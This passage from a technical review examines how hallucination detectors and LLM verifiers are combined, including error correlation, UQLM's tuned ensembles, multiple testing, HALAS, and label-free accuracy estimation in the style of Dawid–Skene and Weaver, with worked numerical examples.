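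Forbes and colleagues gave no error bars, and a gain of 0.006 on 238 biographies could easily be chance. A standard approximation for comparing two correlations on the same items gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.004 to 0.016 for the difference. The approximation is less reliable when many ratings are extreme, as they are here, so the true uncertainty may be larger. They could have checked this with a paired bootstrap, which redraws the biographies at random many times and recalculates the difference each time.

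This comparison understates the ensemble's practical value, though, because identifying 0.8 as the best of the seven temperatures required the human ratings. A user with no labels would more likely have chosen temperature 0, the usual setting for repeatable results. The average beat temperature 0 by 0.009, and the same approximation gives an interval of about 0.002 to 0.016. Averaging therefore probably gave a small gain over that default, but it required seven times as many queries.

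Even an unlimited number of runs would have raised the correlation with the human ratings only from 0.901 to about 0.903. This estimate comes from Dawes's formula and assumes that the average correlations stay at their published values, 0.886 between a run and the human ratings and 0.962 between two runs. The formula reproduces the 0.901 from those averages. By the same formula, one call each to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would do about as well as seven calls to GPT-4.

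Averaging repeated runs removes the random error in a judge's score but not the errors the judge makes every time. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) illustrates this, although its judge rated flattery rather than hallucination. The judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The scores for a given response barely varied at temperature 0 and varied far more at 1.0, but the rank correlation between the mean score and the intended level of flattery was about 0.88 at all three temperatures.

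A judge can also be consistent but inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models rated responses by GPT-2, and their ratings correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.28 and 0.34). Averaging repeated runs of such a judge would make its score steadier but not much more accurate.

### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Forbes and colleagues published the correlations between all their metrics, and it is tempting to use these to check whether the errors are diverse. But good detectors should have correlated scores, because they all respond to the truth. Their errors are what remains after removing the part of each score that the truth explains. If two detectors have correlations a and b with the truth and a correlation s with each other, their error correlation is

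(s − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

This is zero when s equals ab. For example, two detectors that each have a correlation of 0.8 with the truth will have a correlation of 0.64 with each other even if their errors are unrelated. If we treat the human ratings as the truth, the published figures give these results.

| Pair | Correlation between scores | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and QAGS | 0.74 | 0.24 |
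| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| SMART-1 and SummaC (convolutional version) | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 at temperatures 0 and 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judges agree with each other slightly more than SMART-1 and SummaC do, but the judges' errors are far less alike. Much of the judges' agreement comes from cases where both are right. The agreement between SMART-1 and SummaC mostly reflects something other than accuracy, perhaps how closely the sentences resemble those in the source.

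These figures count against Forbes and colleagues' claim that their metrics "certainly" met the first condition because they came from different families. SMART and SummaC are separate families, and each got full weight in the average, but they made largely the same mistakes. Errors across the seven GPT-4 runs are even more correlated, typically at about 0.82. At that level, averaging the seven runs removes about 15% of the error variance, compared with 86% if the errors were uncorrelated.

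The error correlations in the table are probably somewhat too high because the human ratings contain mistakes. If an annotator wrongly marks a true sentence as false, every metric that accepts it appears to make the same mistake. A later study of nine LLM judges measured shared errors directly.

### Equal votes in later studies

More recent results fit the two conditions fairly well. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models that return a verdict with a probability instead of writing text, which makes them fast and cheap. For each of five types of hallucination, the three best models were combined by majority vote, which is the yes-or-no counterpart of a plain average because every model counts equally.

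| Type of hallucination | Balanced accuracy of the three models | Majority vote against the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9%, 77.8%, 75.0% | about 1 point better |
| Fabricated or unverifiable | 82.7%, 80.7%, 79.9% | about 1 point better |
| Conflicts with the source | 82.7%, 82.5%, 75.8% | worse |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3%, 69.0%, 67.0% | worse |
| Breaks instructions | 71.1%, 64.5%, 62.5% | worse |

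The vote helped where the three models were within four points of each other and hurt where the gap was more than six. This is what the second condition predicts, but five cases are too few to establish a rule, and differences in error correlation could also have contributed.

Using the same models in sequence worked better. Each answer went to the best model first, and to the next one only if the best model's confidence was low. This beat the best single model by 1.9 to 3.3 points on the first three types, and the paired-bootstrap intervals excluded zero. It barely helped on the last two. Weaker models affect the result only when the strongest has low confidence, so their errors can do less harm than in a vote. The method requires knowing which model is strongest, which Liu, Xue and colleagues determined using labels.

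Voting did no better on real conversations. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled 800 answers that people had received from chatbots in 2023 and found hallucinations in 31.4% of them. They then tested six open models as detectors. The models' F1 scores ranged from 38.5% to 63.9%, and three different majority votes scored between 58.9% and 62.7%. Voting was much safer than picking a model at random, but none of the votes matched the best model.

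Ren and colleagues suggest that the models made correlated errors, but unequal quality could explain the result just as well. The best of the three votes combined models with F1 scores of 63.9%, 61.7% and 51.6%, and the worst added two more models that scored below 52%. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how often the models were wrong on the same answers.

### Why the conditions need true labels

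Both conditions are about errors, which are differences from the truth. Without true labels, we can see how detectors relate to one another but not how they relate to the truth. Suppose two detectors' scores have a correlation of 0.60. This could happen because each has a correlation of 0.77 with the truth and their errors are unrelated, in which case averaging them would work well. It could also happen because both measure only the length of the answer and have no relation to the truth.

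Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, published a formula in the mid-1990s that separates what people can measure without labels from what they can't. For a plain average,

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − disagreement

where disagreement is the mean squared distance between each member's score and the average. Suppose two detectors give an answer risk scores of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average is 0.7, so the disagreement is 0.04. If the answer is hallucinated and its true score is 1, the members' squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13, and the average has a squared error of 0.09. If the answer is correct and its true score is 0, the members' mean squared error is 0.53 and the average's is 0.49. The disagreement is 0.04 either way.

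High disagreement indicates some error among the members, because their mean squared error can't be smaller than their disagreement. Low disagreement is harder to interpret because members can agree closely and still be wrong, as Krogh and Vedelsby point out.

The size of each detector's errors is also unknown. Standardising gives all the scores the same spread, whether or not they are accurate. A detector's record on other tasks isn't a safe guide either, since the best kind of detector in *OpenHalDet* changed from task to task.

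If some answers have ground-truth labels, we can estimate the size of the detectors' errors and the correlation between them, and choose weights accordingly. But a combination with fitted weights can still do worse than a single detector. *PARALLAX* trained a combination of detectors on labelled answers from TruthfulQA, and the combination's AUROC was 0.031 below that of the best single detector. Some methods try to infer each detector's accuracy from agreement alone, but they have to assume something about how the errors are related, which can't be estimated from unlabelled scores.

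## Weights tuned on graded answers: the UQLM toolkit

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), who work at the American healthcare company CVS Health, argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* that a busy chatbot writes too many answers for people to check each one, and that checking a random sample isn't enough when errors are dangerous. But a company can usually grade some of the answers. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore average several detectors, as Forbes and colleagues did, but use graded answers to decide how much each detector counts. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the free software that does this.

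### Putting unlike scores on one scale

Every score in UQLM runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more confidence that the answer is right, the opposite of the earlier risk scores. The software flags an answer if its score falls below a threshold.

Some of the detectors measure consistency between the original answer and m further samples. One of them, non-contradiction probability, works much like the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT with the scale reversed:

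non-contradiction = (1/m) × Σ (1 − p_j)

Here p_j is the probability that the original answer and sample j contradict each other, averaged over both orders of input to the entailment model. If three samples have contradiction probabilities of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.90, the score is (0.98 + 0.96 + 0.10)/3, or 0.68.

Other detectors use token probabilities. Minimum token probability is simply the lowest value in the answer:

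minimum token probability = min p_t

An answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 scores 0.40, the lowest of the three. Computing this score adds no cost if the model's provider reveals the probabilities. UQLM also includes LLM judges, which rate an answer as incorrect (0), uncertain (0.5) or correct (1).

Semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers across different meanings, needs more conversion because it rises with uncertainty and can exceed 1. With m + 1 answers, its largest possible value is ln(m + 1), which occurs when every answer has a different meaning. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore use

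confidence = 1 − SE / ln(m + 1)

Suppose 12 of 16 answers share one meaning and 4 share another. The entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or 0.56, and ln 16 is 2.77, so the confidence is 1 − 0.56/2.77 = 0.80.

That 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance of being right. The score also depends on the number of sampled answers. An even split between two meanings scores 0.75 with 16 answers but 0.61 with six, so anyone who reduces the number of samples to save money needs to choose the threshold again.

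### Choosing the weights

The ensemble is a weighted average of the K scores:

ensemble = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

A search program tries many sets of weights on the graded answers and keeps the best. The weights must add up to 1 and can't be negative, so the search can give a detector that ranks answers backwards a weight of zero, but can't reverse its ranking. The search can either maximize AUROC and pick a threshold afterwards, which suits someone who may want to move the threshold later, or choose the weights and threshold together to maximize F1.

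CVS Health's *Tunable Ensemble for LLM Uncertainty (Advanced)* works through an example with GPT-4o-mini and 100 graded arithmetic problems. The search gave non-contradiction a weight of 0.834, the judge 0.123, average token probability 0.040 and exact match, the share of samples identical to the original answer, 0.0025. To one problem, the model correctly answered 145, but the judge, which was also GPT-4o-mini, called this incorrect. The ensemble's score was

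0.834 × 0.976 + 0.123 × 0 + 0.040 × 0.999 + 0.0025 × 0.6 ≈ 0.856

The threshold was 0.74, so the ensemble accepted the answer. With these weights, an answer can pass despite a low judge score, but it then needs a non-contradiction score of about 0.84 instead of 0.69 if the other two scores are close to 1.

Good weights depend on accurate grades. Users supply questions with reference answers, and can also supply their own rule for comparing the LLM's answers with the reference answers. If they don't supply a rule, a model does the grading. Bouchard and colleagues say this is the LLM that wrote the answers, while the CVS Health guide names a separate model from the firm Vectara. If the same LLM writes, judges and grades the answers, it may make the same mistakes as judge and grader, and the search will then give the judge too much weight.

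Someone with no graded answers can use the toolkit's default weights. These are 0.56 for non-contradiction, 0.14 for exact match and 0.30 for a model's judgment of its own answer, and they come from earlier work by Jiuhai Chen and Jonas Mueller. Any other choice of detectors gets equal weights by default.

### The ensemble against the best single detector

Bouchard and Chauhan tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of six question sets. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic problems, CSQA and AI2-ARC are multiple choice, and NQ-Open and PopQA ask for short factual answers. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both long superseded, answered each question once and then generated 15 more answers to it. For five-fold cross-validation, the researchers split the questions into five parts, tuned the method on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

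The table gives F1 scores for Gemini's answers. Each of the three middle columns gives the score of the best detector of its type on each question set.

| Question set | Consistency | Token probability | LLM judge | Tuned ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
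| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

These F1 scores measure how well a method identifies correct answers, not hallucinated ones, so a method that accepts every answer can score well. Gemini got about 70% of the SVAMP problems right, so accepting all its answers would give an F1 of 2 × 0.7/1.7, or 0.82. The best judge scored 0.60 because it rejected nearly half of the correct answers. Newer judges would probably do much better.

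The ensemble clearly beats the best consistency detector only on GSM8K. It ties on two datasets, trails by one point on two others, and trails by four points on PopQA. The PopQA result suggests that the weights were overfitted or that the search missed the best ones. Semantic entropy was the best detector on PopQA, and if it was in the ensemble, giving it all the weight would have matched its score.

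The NQ-Open result also suggests that tuning was unstable. The ensemble's average precision and recall were 0.55 and 0.68, which would give an F1 of 0.61 if they were the same in every fold. The average F1 was only 0.57, so precision and recall probably varied a lot from fold to fold. Semantic entropy alone has no such gap between its average F1 and the F1 calculated from its average precision and recall.

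This comparison understates the ensemble's value, though, because nobody knows in advance which single detector will be best. Semantic entropy was best on four sets and non-contradiction on the other two. Minimum token probability did well on NQ-Open and poorly on GSM8K. Averaged over the six sets, the ensemble scored 0.72, the same as picking the best detector for each set in hindsight. The best judges averaged 0.58. The ensemble's main benefit is therefore protection against choosing a bad detector.

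Even that benefit is smaller than it looks, because tuning an ensemble requires graded answers, which can also be used to find the best single detector. With 800 graded answers in each round of tuning, this method would rarely have picked a detector much worse than the best one. A fair test compares tuned weights with a single detector chosen on the same answers, and this table gives little evidence that the tuned weights do better.

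An expanded version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* provides better evidence, using four answer-writing models. The ensemble beat the best single detector in 18 of 24 cases by AUROC and 16 of 24 by F1. The cases share the same six question sets, so they aren't 24 independent tests, but the advantage is more consistent than it appears in the table.

In their experiments, Bouchard and Chauhan also avoided the method's main burden, grading answers, by choosing questions that a program can grade. A company whose chatbot writes free text would need people to grade its answers. At five minutes each, 800 answers would take about 67 hours.

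### Deciding which answers people should check

A company can use the scores to block low-confidence answers or send them to a person. On NQ-Open, Gemini got 28% of the questions right. Of the answers that the best consistency detector scored at 0.6 or higher, 63% were right.

That improvement comes from removing most of the answers. Bouchard and Chauhan don't report how many were left, but the precision and recall of semantic entropy allow an estimate, assuming semantic entropy was the detector used. At the threshold with the best F1, it kept 64% of the correct answers, or about 179 of the 280 per 1,000 questions, and 51% of the answers it kept were right. Raising that to 63% requires a stricter threshold, which can keep at most the same 179 correct answers, and so at most 284 answers overall. The filter therefore removes at least 716 of every 1,000 answers, including at least 100 or so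 correct ones, and over a third of the answers it keeps are wrong.

Having people review low-confidence answers avoids discarding the correct ones, but it takes time. Bouchard and Chauhan expect this to be far more efficient than reviewing answers at random. The gain depends on how often the model is wrong. The next table gives estimates of it based on published precision and recall. The first two columns use results for semantic entropy, and the toolkit's example, which had 100 test problems, uses results for the tuned ensemble.

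| | NQ-Open | SVAMP | Toolkit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers that are wrong | 72% | 30% | 11% |
| Answers flagged for review | 65% | 26% | 7% |
| Flagged answers that are wrong | 84% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong answers that escape review | 24% | 35% | 55% |

On NQ-Open, a reviewer who reads flagged answers finds only 1.2 times as many errors per hour as one who reads answers at random, because most answers are wrong. The ratio is about 2.5 on SVAMP and 6.5 in the toolkit example. But in that example, the ensemble flagged only seven answers and missed six of the eleven errors. Its published F1 of 0.956 barely reflects these misses, since accepting every answer would have scored 0.942. The F1 would be 0.56 if hallucinated answers were the class to find.

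Reviewers who check only the flagged answers also learn nothing about errors in the rest, so they still need a random sample to estimate how often the system hallucinates.

The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to check an answer. If missing an error is 20 times as bad, any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong is worth checking. This rule requires actual probabilities, which a weighted average of raw scores doesn't provide.

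### Calibrated scores on a budget

In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) turn each score into a probability before combining the scores. They sort graded answers into overlapping groups with similar content, find the group where the predicted and actual error rates differ most, adjust that group's probabilities, and repeat until no group has a large gap. They then combine the calibrated scores with logistic regression, which adds up the weighted log odds of each score s, ln(s/(1 − s)), and converts the total back into a probability.

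Log odds stretch the ends of the scale. The step from 0.98 to 0.99 counts about as much as the step from 0.50 to 0.67, but it counts for very little in a plain weighted average. This may help when most scores are bunched near 1. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression, but they dropped it because most single detectors did better. They don't describe calibrating the scores first, which might explain the difference.

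Since some scores need many model calls, Valentin and colleagues also limit the number of calls and look for the best combination within that limit. About ten scores give only around a thousand combinations, and fitting them all took 1.8 seconds. The table gives F1 scores, again with acceptable answers as the class to find.

| Task | Best single score | All scores combined | Calls needed to match the full combination |
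|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.861 | 0.911 | more than 5 |
| HaluEval (summaries) | 0.760 | 0.767 | 2 |
| BIG-bench (mixed tasks) | 0.647 | 0.597 | 2 |
| FEVER (claims and evidence) | 0.933 | 0.937 | 3 |

The combination improved results by a large margin only on TriviaQA, the one task that included detectors based on repeated samples. On BIG-bench, its F1 was lower than the best single score's, but its accuracy was higher (65.9% against 64.2%). The reduction in calls is more impressive than the gains on the other tasks. On TriviaQA, a combination limited to five calls (0.862) did about as well as SelfCheckGPT with ten extra samples (0.861). In a separate test on another model's answers, combining SelfCheckGPT with asking an LLM once whether the answer was true worked as well with three calls as SelfCheckGPT alone did with nine.

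Comparing repeated samples doesn't suit some tasks. Valentin and colleagues give the example of asking for a lunch recipe and getting a tomato soup in one answer and a quinoa salad in another. The instructions contradict each other, but neither answer is a hallucination. A score with weights tuned on trivia, where consistency works well, would flag many good answers to open-ended requests like this.

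### Combining scores by multiple testing

Fitting weights requires examples of both right and wrong answers. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* needs only a set of questions that a model is known to answer well. For each detector, it measures how unusual a new question's risk score would be among these:

p = (1 + number of good questions with a score at least as high) / (1 + number of good questions)

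If 29 of 999 good questions score at least as high as the new one, p is 30/1,000, or 0.030. Converting scores to p-values puts all the detectors on the same scale, whatever their original units.

The method then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. For four detectors and a target of 10% false alarms, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, before a small safety margin. The method flags the question if any p-value is within its limit, so one very extreme score can be enough, as can several less extreme ones together. If the p-values are 0.030, 0.034, 0.035 and 0.200, the first two exceed their limits but the third is within 0.036, so the method flags the question.

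In theory, the limits keep false alarms below the target even when the detectors are correlated, if the set of good questions is large enough. The experiments used 1,000, which is too few for a strong guarantee, so the researchers adjusted the limits to produce 10% false alarms in practice.

The method's results resemble the UQLM ensemble's. On TriviaQA, it caught 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points more hallucinations than the best single detector for three of four models, and 3.1 points fewer for the fourth. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, it trailed the best single detector by 0.4 to 4.4 points for all four models. Combining detectors again protects against choosing a poor one. Lexical similarity, which measures word overlap between samples, was the best single detector for two models on CoQA, but on TriviaQA it caught only 30% to 57% of hallucinations, while the combined method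 caught 82% to 91%.

The answer key here was ROUGE-L, which is also how lexical similarity compares samples, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

### Moving a tuned combination to another system

The same graded answers could be used for several systems if a combination tuned on one also worked on the others. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested this on speech recognition, where a hallucination is transcribed text that doesn't correspond to any sound in the recording. Their dataset contains 3,611 clips from company earnings calls, each transcribed by seven systems. Two annotators marked the hallucinations in each clip, with high initial agreement (a kappa of 0.87), and a third settled disagreements.

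For each system, Barański and colleagues trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to combine seven metrics, including word error rate, BERTScore and perplexity.

| Training data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target system only | 0.829 |
| The six other systems | 0.828 |
| All seven systems | 0.835 |

A combination trained only on the other six systems' output did as well as one trained on the target system's own output. Barański and colleagues conclude that the dataset can train detectors for any speech recognition system, but their test was easy in several ways. The other six systems supplied about six times as much training data as the target system, which could have offset a loss from switching systems. Four of the seven systems are versions of OpenAI's Whisper, so a detector tested on one Whisper version was always trained partly on output from the others. The systems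 also tend to produce the same hallucinations. Thirteen words and phrases, such as "thank you" and "okay", appeared in the hallucinations of all seven. Every clip also came from the same kind of recording.

Most of the metrics also require a correct transcript of the clip, which users of speech recognition don't have. The combination can help researchers separate hallucinations from ordinary mishearings in graded material, but it can't monitor new recordings.

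HALAS therefore supports reusing a combination across systems that do the same job and make similar errors, but not across tasks. The UQLM results give reason to doubt that reuse across tasks would work. Minimum token probability would get a large weight on NQ-Open, and that weight would make the ensemble less accurate on GSM8K, even though the same model answered both sets. A company that changes its model might be able to keep its old weights, but one that starts using its chatbot for a new kind of question should first grade some answers to those questions.

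## Estimating each detector's accuracy without labels: Weaver

Grading answers for every new kind of question is expensive, so it would help to measure each detector's accuracy without grading anything. Detectors that are usually right must also usually agree with one another, and under certain assumptions we can work out each detector's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. Statisticians developed this idea for medical records decades ago. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) applies it to 33 AI models that check other models' answers, in a system called Weaver.

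### Error rates from medical records

Two doctors may record different things about the same patient, and often no test can settle who is right. Walter and Irwig, writing about measurement error in medicine, warn that treating the senior doctor as correct biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. If a junior doctor notices a symptom that the senior one missed, the junior's correct observation is counted as an error.

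Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true condition. A typical run goes like this:

1. Take the majority view as a provisional diagnosis for each patient.
2. Compare each doctor's records with the provisional diagnoses to estimate how often that doctor makes each kind of mistake.
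3. Recalculate the diagnoses as probabilities, giving more weight to doctors who make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an example of the EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as slow but sure. For each doctor, it produces a table with the probability of each rating given each true condition. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies the model to dentists assessing teeth and anaesthetists rating patients' health. The "doctors" can also be diagnostic tests, according to the guide to the statistics software Stan. A hallucination detector that labels answers "hallucinated" or "correct" is much like a diagnostic test with two outcomes.

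### Three detectors and no labels

A small example shows where the information comes from. Suppose that three detectors, A, B and C, have unknown accuracies and each label the same large set of answers. They make mistakes independently, and each has the same error rate on hallucinated answers as on correct ones.

Two detectors agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, then

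agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Let s be 2 × accuracy − 1, so that s is 0 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Rearranging the equation gives

2 × agreement − 1 = s_A × s_B

Agreement needs no labels, so we can simply count it for each pair.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the results for the two pairs that include A, and dividing by the result for B and C, cancels everything except s_A squared:

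s_A = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

Then s_B = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and s_C = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, so the accuracies of A, B and C are 90%, 80% and 70%. Two detectors would not be enough, because a single agreement rate can't determine two accuracies.

Once we know the accuracies, the best way to combine independent votes is to weight each one by the log odds of the detector's accuracy. The weight for A is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and the weights for B and C are 1.39 and 0.85. B and C add up to 2.23, so together they narrowly outvote A.

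If half of the answers in this example are hallucinated, the weighted vote always gives the same verdict as a simple majority. It is right 90.2% of the time, hardly better than A alone. The weights are still useful because they show how far to trust each verdict. If A and B flag an answer and C doesn't, the answer has a 94% chance of being hallucinated. If B and C flag it and A doesn't, the chance is only 51%. A simple majority treats both cases as two votes to one, but someone with time to check only some of the flagged answers would want to treat them differently.

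We can't tell from the agreement rates alone whether all three detectors do better than chance or all three do worse, in which case every verdict should be reversed. If the three accuracies were 10%, 20% and 30%, A and B would both be right 2% of the time and both wrong 72% of the time, so they would still agree on 74% of answers. The other two agreement rates would also be unchanged. A single detector that does worse than chance is easier to spot, because it would agree with each of the others less than half the time. We therefore have to assume that most of the detectors are better than chance.

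The estimates are also sensitive to noise. With only 100 answers, the agreement rate for B and C has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If it came out at 57% instead of 62%, the formula would give A an accuracy of 102%.

### A test on real classifiers

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell solved the three-detector case in the same way in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014). They tested the method on NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a program that sorts noun phrases from the web into categories such as "river" and "beverage". NELL has several classifiers for each category. One uses the spelling of a phrase, for example, and another uses the verbs that appear with it. Platanios and colleagues had about 20,000 labelled phrases for each of 15 categories. They estimated the classifiers' error rates without the labels, then used the labels to check the estimates.

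With three classifiers and the assumption of independent errors, the estimated error rates were off by 2.82 percentage points on average, which is a lot when many of the true rates are below 10%. Some estimates even fell outside the possible range. Chance can't explain this with 20,000 phrases per category. The classifiers were making the same mistakes. On average, a pair was wrong together roughly nine times as often as it would have been if their errors were independent.

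Platanios and colleagues then dropped the assumption. Without it, the joint error rate of every group of classifiers becomes a separate unknown, so four classifiers have 15 unknowns but only 11 agreement rates, and infinitely many solutions fit. They chose the solution in which the errors come closest to being independent, and required every error rate to be below 50% to rule out the reversed solution. The average gap between the estimated and true error rates fell to 0.49 points, though this version also used a fourth classifier. It ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories.

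The method did less well on a harder task, identifying from brain scans which of two passages of a novel a person was reading. Its estimates were off by 11.0 points with four classifiers and 4.4 points with eight. The classifiers had higher error rates than in NELL, so agreement among them was weaker evidence of which ones were right.

Logic can supply some of the missing information. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, a follow-up with the same main title, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) add rules such as "nothing belongs to both of these categories". If the classifiers' outputs break a rule, at least one classifier must be wrong. The same method could work for hallucinations. If a detector accepts both "the FDA approved the vaccine in 2019" and "the FDA approved the vaccine in 2021", we know it has made a mistake without looking up the date.

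### Why the base rate matters

Real detectors are rarely wrong equally often on hallucinated and correct answers. Let d be a detector's recall minus its false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers it flags, and let p be the share of answers that are hallucinated. If errors are independent once we know whether an answer is hallucinated, the covariance between the flags of detectors i and j is

covariance = p(1 − p) × d_i × d_j

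Three detectors again give three equations, but now they determine each d only if we know p. We can then calculate a detector's false-alarm rate and recall from p, d and the share of answers it flags. Suppose that p is 30%, a detector flags 35% of all answers, and d is 0.5. Its false-alarm rate is 0.35 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 20%, and its recall is 70%. If we wrongly assumed that p was 50%, the same data would give a d of about 0.46, a false-alarm rate of 12% and a recall of 58%.

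The method in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) needs no labels because it also uses a similar pattern among groups of three detectors. Weaver instead estimates p directly from a few graded answers, which is usually simpler.

Estimating p also improves the final decision. If B and C flag an answer and A doesn't, the chance of a hallucination is 51% when half of all answers are hallucinated, but 31% when three in ten are.

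### Weak supervision and Weaver

Machine-learning researchers took up these ideas because training data is expensive to label. In weak supervision, people write many rough rules or collect judgments from many non-experts. A statistical model then infers the labels and each source's accuracy from how the sources agree and disagree. For a spam filter, one rule might flag suspicious links and another might flag promises of money. People can rewrite a rule that turns out to be poor.

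Saad-Falcon and colleagues had to adapt the method, partly because nobody can easily rewrite an existing AI model. Their 33 verifiers are LLM judges, which give a yes-or-no verdict, and reward models, which give a numerical score for how well a response matches human preferences. The verifiers range in size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some are far better than others, and their scores are on different scales.

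The task is to pick a correct response from many attempts. Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 responses to each question. Weaver then works as follows:

1. Every verifier scores every response, and Weaver rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Weaver turns each score into a vote for "correct" or "incorrect", with a threshold chosen on a small set of labelled questions, about 1% of the total. The same questions give an estimate of the share of responses that are correct.
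3. It drops verifiers that give nearly everything the same vote. If between 20% and 80% of responses are correct, it drops any verifier that approves fewer than 20% or more than 80% of them.
4. It counts how often each pair of verifiers votes the same way or differently, and searches for the accuracies that best reproduce those counts. With all 33 verifiers, there would be 528 pairs and only 66 unknown rates, so an exact fit is unlikely and Weaver minimizes the squared mismatch.
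5. It combines the votes into a probability that each response is correct, and picks the response with the highest probability.

For the search in step 4, Weaver assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. The probability that verifiers i and j both approve a response is then

q × P(i approves a correct one) × P(j approves a correct one) + (1 − q) × P(i approves a wrong one) × P(j approves a wrong one)

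where q is the share of responses that are correct. Step 5 uses the same assumption to multiply the evidence from all the votes, which amounts to adding up log odds.

Weaver picked a correct response to 79.4% of questions on average when it used every verifier, and 85.2% after it dropped the extreme ones. The gain was larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%. A verifier that approves everything adds noise to the pair counts and provides almost no information.

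To rule out the reversed solution, Weaver also needs most of its verifiers to beat chance. Saad-Falcon and colleagues made this more likely by first excluding reward models that did no better than random selection on the benchmarks' training questions. That check used labels in addition to the 1%.

### Results on reasoning and mathematics

Weaver was tested on four sets of questions with known answers: MATH500, GPQA Diamond, and parts of MMLU and MMLU Pro, which cover many academic subjects.

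| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's first response | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer among 100 responses | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, one response | 74.0% | 86.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 81.0% | 91.9% |

A perfect verifier would reach 91.9%, the share of questions for which at least one of the 100 responses is correct. Weaver comes within about four points of this. It also slightly outperforms o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, although Llama is a weaker model and got no further training.

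The 18.6-point lead over the plain average exaggerates the benefit of weighting. That average used the top ten reward models from a public ranking, which may have been a poor choice for these questions. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave Weaver and a plain average the same verifiers, Weaver led by between 2.4 and 10.1 points. They fitted curves to the results for different numbers of responses. Averaged over the four sets, the curves level off at about 87% for Weaver and 84% for a plain average. So most of the improvement over a single response seems to come from having many responses and many verifiers, and the weights add a few points.

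Weights fitted with all the labels beat plain averaging by 7.8 points on average and by 11.2 at most. Keeping only the best verifiers, also chosen with all the labels, gained 3.6 points on average. These figures show what good weights could achieve, but having all the labels would make a verifier unnecessary. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted the weights directly on 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Agreement among the verifiers therefore provides a lot of information that a few labels can't.

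Combining different verifiers helped more than running one verifier repeatedly. On three of the question sets, the best reward model averaged 78.2%, and the five best together averaged 82.3%. Running the best one five times with different prompts gave 77.0%. The same was true of the LLM judges, which is consistent with the small gain Forbes and colleagues got from running GPT-4 seven times.

Running 33 models on 100 responses takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's output. They report that it cuts the computation for checking responses by 99.97%, and the total, including writing the responses, by about 97%. On GPQA Diamond, it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy, or about 95% of Weaver's gain over Llama's first response. They trained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, so the training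 questions were very similar to the test questions, and it might do much worse on another subject.

### How many labels Weaver needs

One per cent of a 500-question test is five questions, but Llama generated 100 responses to each, so the labels cover 500 responses. A program can grade them all in moments if each question has a known answer. People reading free-text answers at five minutes each would need about 42 hours.

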